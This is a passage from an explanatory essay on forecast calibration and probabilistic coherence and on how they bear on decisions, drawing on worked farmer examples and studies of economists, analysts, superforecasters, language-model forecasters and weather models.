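The farmer's total loss from trusting the forecasts depends only on how many of the days she leaves the hay out are wet, and decision calibration fixes that number. She therefore loses the same amount in every case consistent with decision calibration. In one of those cases every forecast is exactly right, and no policy can do better than trusting them. Any other policy therefore has a worst-case loss at least as large as the loss from trusting the forecasts.

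A weaker guarantee can change whether she should act on the forecasts. Suppose she knows only that B's average forecast over the 100 days equals the base rate of 0.2. If she trusts his forecasts, she pays a total of 6 to protect the hay on 20 days, and in the worst case all 20 wet days are among the other 80, so she loses 26. If she ignores the forecasts and never protects the hay, she is certain to lose 20. Never protecting it is therefore the cautious policy, even though B is in fact calibrated and she would have lost only 14 by trusting him. If she instead knows that the average forecast matches the frequency of wet days within each of several ranges of forecasts, she should act on the average forecast in each range and ignore differences within it.

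Kiyani and colleagues tested a cautious policy of this kind on daily bicycle rentals. A small neural network forecast demand, and the decision was whether to staff at 80, 100 or 120 percent of the normal level. Training ensured that the network's errors, weighted by the size of the forecast, averaged approximately to zero. On ordinary test data, trusting the forecasts gave an average utility of 0.474, compared with 0.463 for the cautious policy. The researchers then altered the outcomes to make trusting the forecasts as harmful as possible while keeping the training guarantee true. Trusting the forecasts then gave 0.393, compared with 0.412 for the cautious policy. A similar test on California house prices showed the same pattern.

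The altered outcomes came from the theory, so the cautious policy's better results on them are unsurprising. The experiment is more useful for estimating how much utility the cautious policy loses when nothing is wrong, which was about 2 percent for the bicycles and 4 percent for the houses.

### Checking the guarantee from a record

All these guarantees are about frequencies, which the farmer has to estimate from a limited number of days. Calibration decision loss can't in general be estimated this way. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, imagine a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. He almost certainly never announces the same number twice, so in hindsight we can make a rule that matches each forecast to the weather that followed and is right every day. Compared with following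 that rule, trusting him appears to lose at least 1/9 a day in the problem with squared errors, however long the record is, even though the true loss from trusting him is zero.

Bairaktari and colleagues conclude that no measure of miscalibration can both put a limit on what every user loses by taking the forecasts at face value and approach zero on long records from calibrated forecasters.

One response is to allow fewer corrections in hindsight. Gopalan and colleagues show that we can estimate the loss if we consider only corrections that preserve the order of the forecasts, such as changing C's 0.9 and 0 to 0.6 and 0.1. They also prove that no amount of data is enough to estimate it if we consider all corrections that change gradually with the forecast.

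Allowing only corrections that preserve the order of the forecasts can hide a serious error. This happens with the forecaster who announces 0.1 for B's wetter days and 0.6 for the drier ones. When protecting the hay costs 0.3, his follower protects it on the 80 drier days and loses 36. The best correction that preserves the order is never to protect the hay, which loses 20. A farmer who noticed the reversal would lose only 14. The avoidable loss is therefore 16 under the restricted measure instead of 22.

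Bairaktari and colleagues prefer to change how people use the forecasts. Before acting on a forecast, a user rounds it up or down at random to a multiple of 1/*m*, so that the rounded value equals the forecast on average. With *m* = 4, she would treat a forecast of 0.3 as 0.25 with probability 0.8 and as 0.5 with probability 0.2. Many days then share the same rounded forecast, so people can use a record to check how often it rains after each one.

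Their measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss, chooses *m* to balance the error from rounding against the miscalibration of the rounded forecasts. Someone who rounds this way and trusts the result loses at most four times the measure, compared with exchanging any of her acts for others. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error in estimating the measure from *T* days shrinks like 1/√*T*, compared with 1/*T*^(1/3) for the best earlier measures with the same guarantee. For a million days, these rates are 1/1,000 and 1/100. Rounding discards small differences between forecasts, which the farmer could rarely have verified.

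### Combining calibrated forecasters

The theorem covers policies that use one forecaster's announcements. A farmer who listens to two forecasters may be able to do better than either set of forecasts alone would allow. Guo, Li and Mu (2026) give an example with two calibrated forecasters in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, which we can spread over 90 days.

| | Days 1–30 | Days 31–60 | Days 61–90 |
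|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second forecaster | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Frequency of rain | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

We can work out the last row from the other two. The second forecaster announces 2/3 only on days 1–30, so it rains on 20 of them. The first announces 1/3 on days 1–60, so it rains on 20 of those. These must be the same 20 days, so days 31–60 are all dry. If protection costs 0.5 a day, a farmer who trusts either forecaster alone loses 35. If she uses both forecasts, she protects the hay on the first and last 30 days and loses 30. Averaging the forecasts would give her 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2 for the three periods, none of which matches the actual frequency of rain.

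Usually the forecasts don't determine the frequencies so completely. Guo and colleagues then recommend the policy with the best worst case over all frequencies consistent with both forecasters being calibrated, which they find by linear programming. This policy guarantees at least as much as following the better forecaster alone, since that is one of the policies they compare.

A person can earn more if she also knows how the forecasters' information is related. In another of the paper's examples, it rains on half of all days, and a correct decision pays 3 on a wet day and 1 on a dry one. The first forecaster announces 1/3 or 2/3, and the second announces 1/6 or 3/4. A cautious person who chooses the policy with the best worst case earns 23/14, or about 1.64 a day, the same as if she followed the second forecaster alone. The first forecaster's numbers don't help her because she can't tell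 from calibration what they add to the second's. If she also knew that the forecasters' evidence was independent, given the weather, she could combine their forecasts by Bayes' rule and earn 5/3, or about 1.67.

### What the guarantee means for a single choice

Simeone stresses that trusting a calibrated forecaster is best on average, but not necessarily on each occasion. The average covers every day with the same forecast, and the farmer may know something that distinguishes today from the others. Suppose she sees dark clouds on ten of the 80 days when B announces 0.1, and it rains on six of those ten. At a cost of 0.3, she should protect the hay on the cloudy days, reducing her total loss over the 80 days from 8 to 5. B's calibration gives her no reason to ignore the clouds, because the theorem compares only policies based on the forecast alone.

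The same problem arises in medicine. Gopalan and Hu describe a predictor of disease that is calibrated for the whole population but not for patients with a certain medical history. If there are few such patients, the predictor's overall record will hardly show the error, but those patients still shouldn't rely on its predictions. Multicalibration, a stricter standard, requires calibration within each of a large collection of groups, so it helps patients whose group is in the collection.

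The theorem also assumes that the stakes are the same every time. Suppose the farmer's hay is worth twice as much on half of the 80 days when B announces 0.1, while protection still costs 0.3. She leaves the hay out on all 80 days and expects to lose 12, with 4 on the ordinary days and 8 on the others. If the hay is worth double on all eight wet days, she loses 16, although B is calibrated. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) therefore requires forecasts to be calibrated on each set of events with the same utility. The sum of the forecasts in a set then equals the number of events that occur, so a person can work out her total utility in advance without knowing which events will occur.

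On this account, calibration lets someone predict the whole distribution of their results, but it doesn't determine what they should want from it. In Höltgen's example, getting wet without an umbrella is a loss of 3 and carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 1. Someone who wants the highest total utility should take the umbrella when the forecast is above 0.25. Someone who cares only about avoiding the worst result should take it whenever the forecast is above zero. Both can rely on the same calibrated forecasts, so calibration supports maximising expected utility only for people who want to maximise total utility.

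That is a natural aim for a farmer who makes the same decision every day, but it is less obviously right for a rare decision with high stakes. Höltgen discusses the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent. The number presumably came from records of women with the same genetic mutation, so it depended on the doctors' choice of reference class. She had one decision to make, and a single event cannot match a forecast of 87 percent, whether or not it happens.

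Höltgen answers that we should judge the policy behind a decision and not the decision alone. He adds that a good record still gives some reason to rely on the next forecast. Suppose a method's forecasts are too high by an average of 0.2 over a large population of cases. Fewer than 0.4 percent of possible samples of 500 cases would show an average error below 0.05. If the 500 cases resemble a random sample, a good record over them is therefore good evidence about the population. It is much weaker evidence about the next case, but it still gives a person more reason to expect an event forecast at 0.87 than one forecast at 0.13.

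But a reason to expect an event doesn't by itself justify a particular trade between a sure loss and a possible one. The theorem justifies that trade by adding up losses over many occasions. These can involve different forecasters, since calibrated sets of forecasts remain calibrated when combined. A person can therefore treat her many small decisions about hay, umbrellas and repairs as one long series. A decision about surgery or selling the farm, however, may matter more than all the others combined, so that they can't make up for a bad result. Höltgen thinks more caution may be sensible in such cases, and the theorem gives no reason to disagree.

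## Evidence from people and forecasting systems

The invented farmer with a credence of 0.05 in rain shows that a coherent person can be badly wrong. Among real people, the coherent might still be more accurate than the incoherent, if the same care or knowledge produces both coherence and accuracy. Researchers have looked for this connection in economists, students, intelligence analysts and language models.

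### Economists and prostate cancer

For *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians* (2016), Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer questioned 133 men at the annual meeting of the American Economic Association about the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. Of these men, 123 were economists. The researchers chose economists partly because people trained in statistics should make fewer careless errors, which should make any link between consistency and accuracy easier to find.

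To measure consistency, the interviewer told each man that among men in their fifties who have no symptoms and are taking the test for the first time, about 5 percent test positive and 2.5 percent have the cancer. The interviewer then asked how probable cancer is after a positive test, and how probable a positive test is for a man with cancer. The men who have cancer and test positive are a share of the 5 percent in the first question and of the 2.5 percent in the second, so the first answer must be exactly half the second. Answers of 0.34 and 0.68 are consistent and match the published estimates, but answers of 0.05 and 0.10, which are well below them, are just as consistent. Berg and colleagues measured inconsistency by how far the ratio of the first answer to the second was from one half, on a logarithmic scale.

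They measured accuracy with different questions. Each man guessed the probability that an American man will be diagnosed with prostate cancer in his lifetime, and the probability that he will die of it. The published figures were 17.7 and 2.8 percent. Each man's inaccuracy was the average distance of his guesses from these figures, again on a logarithmic scale, so a guess of twice the right figure counted the same as a guess of half.

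Among the 125 men with usable answers, inconsistency and inaccuracy were practically uncorrelated (−0.042). The 24 men who were perfectly consistent included the two least accurate in the sample. These 24 were typically wrong by a factor of about 3.5, and the others by a factor of about 2.5.

Berg and colleagues also identified 45 men who made gross errors. Many of them put the probability of cancer after a positive test above 0.5, which is impossible if 5 percent of men test positive and only 2.5 percent have cancer. The 45 men were somewhat more accurate about lifetime risks than the rest.

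The sample was large enough to detect a moderate correlation, but probably not a weak one. The study would have had a 96.7 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 1/3, but only about a 20 percent chance of detecting one of 0.1.

Forty-six percent of the men in the survey had taken the PSA test, and inconsistency made almost no difference to whether they had. Doctors' advice mattered much more. Men who said a doctor had influenced them were 27 percentage points more likely to have taken the test, after adjustment for age, beliefs and other factors. Only 46 of 128 said they had weighed the pros and cons. These results are weak evidence about whether inconsistency leads to bad decisions, because Berg and colleagues couldn't measure what each man gained or lost by taking the test, and medical organisations disagreed about who should take it.

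The main limitation is that the consistency score depended on one piece of arithmetic about one disease. A man could get the ratio right without knowing anything about prostate cancer, or remember the death rate without being able to work out the ratio. Berg and colleagues tried other definitions of accuracy, including one based on all five probabilities they asked about, and still found no positive correlation. But testing whether coherent people are more accurate in general would require questions about many subjects.

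### Whether incoherence costs money

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) searched the literature for evidence that incoherence harms people. They began with money pumps, in which someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each exchange and go round the circle forever. They found 107 articles on the subject, but none documented anyone being repeatedly exploited this way.

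They then searched for articles on preference reversals. Suppose a woman would rather have lottery ticket A than ticket B, but values A at $3 and B at $5. A trader can sell her B for $5, let her swap it for A, which she prefers, and buy A back for $3. She has lost $2 and has no ticket. Of the 1,036 articles they found, only four reported experiments that tested whether people lost money through such reversals.

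In those four experiments, people generally learned from their losses. In one, the rate of reversals began at 33 percent, halved after three rounds of trading, and was below 5 percent after nine. In another, the number of reversals in one group fell from 55 to 1 after three trades. In a third, people reversed their preferences as often as before, but the average cost of each reversal fell by 39 percent.

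These results partly support the Dutch book argument. Incoherent people lost money when someone traded against them systematically, and most then became more coherent. The results also suggest that the losses don't last long, at least when people can see them happening. A farmer who makes an incoherent decision about her hay, though, may never get such clear feedback.

To check for studies they had missed, Arkes and colleagues wrote to about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list. The researchers suggested ten studies, of which only one seemed worth examining more closely. Its participants divided money between bets in a way that broke the rule that "A and B" can't be more probable than A, but the bets were hypothetical.

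Arkes and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence that there is none. Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, repeats the warning but calls the absence of evidence "striking" and takes it to suggest that many supposed fallacies are harmless. This goes too far, since we should expect little evidence of harm when only four articles in more than a thousand report a test for it. Much of this research also concerns inconsistent preferences, so it has limited bearing on incoherent credences.

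We have much clearer evidence that coherent but inaccurate beliefs can do harm. Arkes and colleagues give the example of someone who is 99 percent sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and 1 percent sure that it does, which is perfectly coherent. A similar belief in the South African government under Thabo Mbeki delayed a treatment programme, and researchers estimate that the delay led to about 330,000 deaths. Someone who was 99.9 percent sure that HIV causes AIDS and 1 percent sure that it doesn't would be incoherent, but would have supported the treatment.

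### Adjusting forecasts to make them coherent

We can also test the value of coherence by changing people's answers. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, by Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), replaces each person's answers to several related questions with the nearest coherent ones. It also gives people more weight in a group average if their original answers needed less adjustment.

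In experiments, 58 psychology students judged the probability of related statements on 60 topics. One set included "Neil Armstrong was the first man to set foot on the moon", the same claim about Buzz Aldrin, and the claim that it was one or the other. The first two probabilities should add up to the third.

Suppose Ann answers 0.9, 0.1 and 1, which is coherent, and Ben answers 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. Ben's first two answers add up to 0.9, but they should add up to his third answer, 0.6. The nearest coherent answers are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7, which would lower his total squared error from 0.57 to 0.54.

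The dominance theorem guarantees this improvement in total accuracy, so an experiment is needed only to measure its size. The theorem does not guarantee that each credence becomes more accurate. Ben's credence in the true statement about Armstrong fell from 0.5 to 0.4, so he became less accurate about the question most people would care about.

The second step has no such guarantee, because it works only if incoherence is a sign of ignorance. One common formula gives each person a weight of e^(−*βd*), where *d* is the distance between their original and adjusted answers and *β* controls how much incoherence lowers the weight. Ann's distance is 0 and Ben's is about 0.17, so if *β* is 10, Ann's weight is 1 and Ben's is about 0.18. Their weighted average for Armstrong is 0.82, compared with 0.65 if they count equally.

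Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed the students' answers to measure the effect of the weights alone. They first made everyone's answers coherent, then compared weighted and unweighted averages. Weighting reduced the average absolute error by up to 21.4 percent. A typical user should expect a smaller gain, because this is the best result from many combinations of formula, penalty and group size, and it comes from simulated groups of 100, made by drawing repeatedly from about 30 students.

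The weights worked better when the related statements were far apart in the questionnaire. People find it harder to be coherent when they can't remember their earlier answers, but someone who knows that Armstrong was first will answer 1, 0 and 1 wherever the statements appear. Someone who is guessing will probably contradict herself, unless the statements are next to each other and she can make the numbers add up. Separating the statements therefore makes incoherence a better sign of ignorance.

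Collins and colleagues also tried weighting people by their coherence on the other 59 topics instead of the one in question. This helped only slightly when the statements were far apart, and hardly at all when they were together. A student who was coherent about the moon landing probably knew something about it, but didn't necessarily know more than others about the remaining topics.

Their second set of data came from four experiments in which 2,858 people worked out probabilities about two species of turtle. The experimenters supplied enough figures to calculate the others by Bayes' rule. Weighting by coherence reduced the error by up to 38.0 percent, and coherence on one part of the task helped predict accuracy on another. Coherence is directly connected to accuracy in this case, because anyone who combines the supplied figures coherently gets the right answer.

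Gigerenzer reports that when 160 gynaecologists were given the relevant percentages, only 21 percent could work out the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. After they learned to restate the percentages as numbers of women, 87 percent could. Teaching people to combine accurate figures coherently makes their conclusions more accurate.

Even in the turtle experiments, coherent answers could be inaccurate. Four people answered 0.5 to every question. Their answers were inaccurate but received a high weight because they were coherent. With the heaviest penalty for incoherence, increasing a group from 25 to 100 people could make the average less accurate, because the larger group was more likely to include one of these four.

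Other researchers have tested these methods on larger groups and on professionals. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011) used nearly half a million probability estimates that about 16,000 people gave for events related to the 2008 American presidential election. Coherent adjustment produced more accurate combined forecasts when it weighted people by measures of their likely credibility than when it used no weights.

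Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, asked 50 British intelligence analysts to judge which of four tribes a detained man in a fictional case belonged to, given the size of each tribe and twelve facts about him. If the facts are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of about 8, 15, 46 and 31 percent. Making the analysts' answers coherent and then averaging them reduced the mean absolute error by 61 percent, but this figure includes the effect of averaging, which often reduces error on its own. The half of the analysts who had used a standard intelligence technique for comparing hypotheses were slightly less accurate and less coherent than the others.

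In *How generalizable is good judgment?* (2017), Mellers, Baker and colleagues tested the coherence of superforecasters, the most accurate 2 percent of participants in a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments. One problem was to estimate the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. Breast cancer affects 1 percent of women like her, and the test is positive for 80 percent of those with cancer and 9.6 percent of those without it. The coherent answer is about 7.8 percent. On such tasks, the superforecasters did at least as well as ordinary forecasters and students.

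The comparison doesn't show that coherence made the superforecasters accurate. They were also more intelligent and open-minded than the average forecaster, and some had training in probability. These differences could explain their success at both kinds of task. Mellers and colleagues report that most earlier studies found only weak connections between coherence and accuracy. Collins and colleagues argue that some of those studies were too small, and that their measures of coherence let opposite errors cancel out while their measures of accuracy did not.

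### Language-model forecasters

Computer scientists became interested in coherence because it can be measured immediately. If we ask a language model about an event in 2028, we can't score its forecast until then, but we can ask it related questions today and check whether the answers are consistent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this check is a good substitute for waiting to score the forecasts.

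The researchers used eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, some of them with different instructions. The questions concerned events in the summer of 2024, after the models' training data ended, so the researchers could calculate Brier scores. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated 1,000 from news articles. They then used the questions to construct ten kinds of consistency check.

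One of their measures of inconsistency is a version of the Dutch book. It is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model under a standard set of market rules. For forecasts of *x* for an event and *y* for its not happening, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(*x*(1 − *y*)) + √((1 − *x*)*y*)).

This is zero if *x* and *y* add up to 1. For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 it is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues set as the limit for passing. The farmer with credences of 0.2 in rain and 0.7 in no rain would narrowly fail, at 0.013. The model o1-mini, which Paleka and colleagues considered one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed this check on 58 percent of the questions from forecasting sites.

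They then compared each forecaster's average inconsistency with its Brier score. Since lower is better for both, a positive correlation means that the more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

| Check | Requirement | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| And | P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
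| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Or | P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check did best on the questions from forecasting sites and remained useful on the others, perhaps partly because it is harder to pass without knowledge. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything passes seven of the ten checks, including negation and paraphrase, but fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. The questions in the turtle experiments were less able to expose people who answered 0.5 throughout.

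These correlations come from a small number of forecasters, several of which used the same model with different instructions. The highest correlation is also likely to be partly luck, because there were ten checks to choose from. Paleka and colleagues say their results may not represent future forecasters, and much more capable models have since replaced the ones they tested, which were all from 2024.

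The researchers also tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more consistent. For each question, they asked GPT-4o-mini related questions, such as the negation or a paraphrase, and adjusted its answers to fit together. The adjusted forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other checks.

This is consistent with the dominance theorem, because the guaranteed gain can be very small and, as with Ben, the forecast for the original question can get worse. The gains in the studies of people came partly from averaging different people's answers and giving more weight to those who seemed to know more, and adjusting one model's answers does neither.

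### Why the survey and the model tests disagree

Berg and colleagues found no correlation between consistency and accuracy, while Paleka and colleagues found a strong one. Both findings may be right, because the studies compared very different groups.

The economists all had similar training, whereas the language models ranged from small, cheap systems to some of the best available in 2024. A more capable model is likely to be both more consistent and more accurate, even if neither quality causes the other. Similarly, height predicts vocabulary in a school with pupils of all ages, but is a poor guide to it in a class of eight-year-olds. Paleka and colleagues accept that differences in ability explain part of their result. They also compared the Brier scores with the models' error rates on university-level questions from a general knowledge test, and found correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38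 for the two sets of forecasting questions. The conditional check therefore predicted forecasting performance better than this test did, but the test is only a rough measure of ability.

The models also provided much more data than the economists. Most models answered 500 sets of questions for each check, so chance had little effect on their average scores. Each economist's consistency score came from two answers, and his accuracy score from two more. If the true correlation were 0.6 but luck accounted for half the variation in each score, the observed correlation would be only about 0.3.

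The third difference, whether consistency and accuracy were measured on the same questions, is probably the most important. Paleka and colleagues built their consistency checks from the questions they used to measure accuracy. Berg and colleagues tested consistency on the results of a medical test and accuracy on lifetime risks. When Collins and colleagues used different general knowledge questions to measure coherence and accuracy, coherent people lost most of their advantage in accuracy. So a forecaster's coherence about rain may be some evidence that she knows about rain, but it gives little reason to trust her forecasts of frost.

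### Forecast scores and weather decisions

An accurate forecaster may not be the best one for a particular decision. Forecasters B and D had equal Brier scores, but which one was more useful to a farmer depended on her cost of protection. In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) found similar differences between two real weather models.

Raeth and Ludwig compared two models' forecasts for Europe in 2021. One was the main forecasting system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere, and the other was ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model trained on past weather. For each forecast, each model produced 50 possible versions of the weather up to 15 days ahead. Raeth and Ludwig used standard scores, including one that extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature. The two models did about equally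 well on that score for temperature.

They then simulated farmers deciding whether to protect crops from frost. Each farmer had plants that would die below some temperature between −4°C and 4°C, and a number *r* between 0 and 1. Failing to protect plants that died cost 10*r*, and protecting plants that didn't need it cost 10(1 − *r*). If we ignore temperatures just above the danger point, where the costs changed gradually, a farmer should protect her plants when the probability of a killing frost is above 1 − *r*. With *r* = 0.6, for example, her threshold is 0.4.

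With forecasts made fifteen days ahead, relying on the machine-learning model lowered costs by up to 15 percent for farmers with hardy plants but raised them by up to 11 percent for farmers whose plants died at milder temperatures. In a similar test on protecting people from heat, with forecasts made ten days ahead, the machine-learning model reduced costs by up to 9 percent when the danger temperature was high. In a third test, wind farms had to promise in advance how much power they would supply, and the two models led to similar costs. Raeth and Ludwig suggest that this is because the wind decision depends on the whole range of possible wind speeds, as the standard scores do, while the frost decision depends mainly on temperatures near the danger point.

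They also measured the gap between each forecast's expected and actual loss, and treated a smaller gap as a sign of better calibration for the decision. However, they calculated the gap for each forecast before averaging, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a gap. Suppose a farmer leaves her hay out on the days when B announces a 0.1 chance of rain. She expects to lose 0.1 each day. Because B is calibrated, she loses 0 on 90% of those days, a gap of 0.1, and 1 on the other 10%, a gap of 0.9, so the average gap is 0.18. The actual losses are therefore better evidence about which model is more useful.

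Those costs are for invented decision-makers who always minimised expected cost, because Raeth and Ludwig couldn't find published figures for real ones. The largest differences come from the most extreme of many combinations of temperature and cost, in a single year. They also checked the two models against different weather records, which might explain some of the difference. But we should expect a reversal like the one in the frost test when two models make their errors at different temperatures. A farmer choosing between these models would need to know the temperature at which her own crop freezes, because the model that saves money for a neighbour with hardier plants may cost her more.
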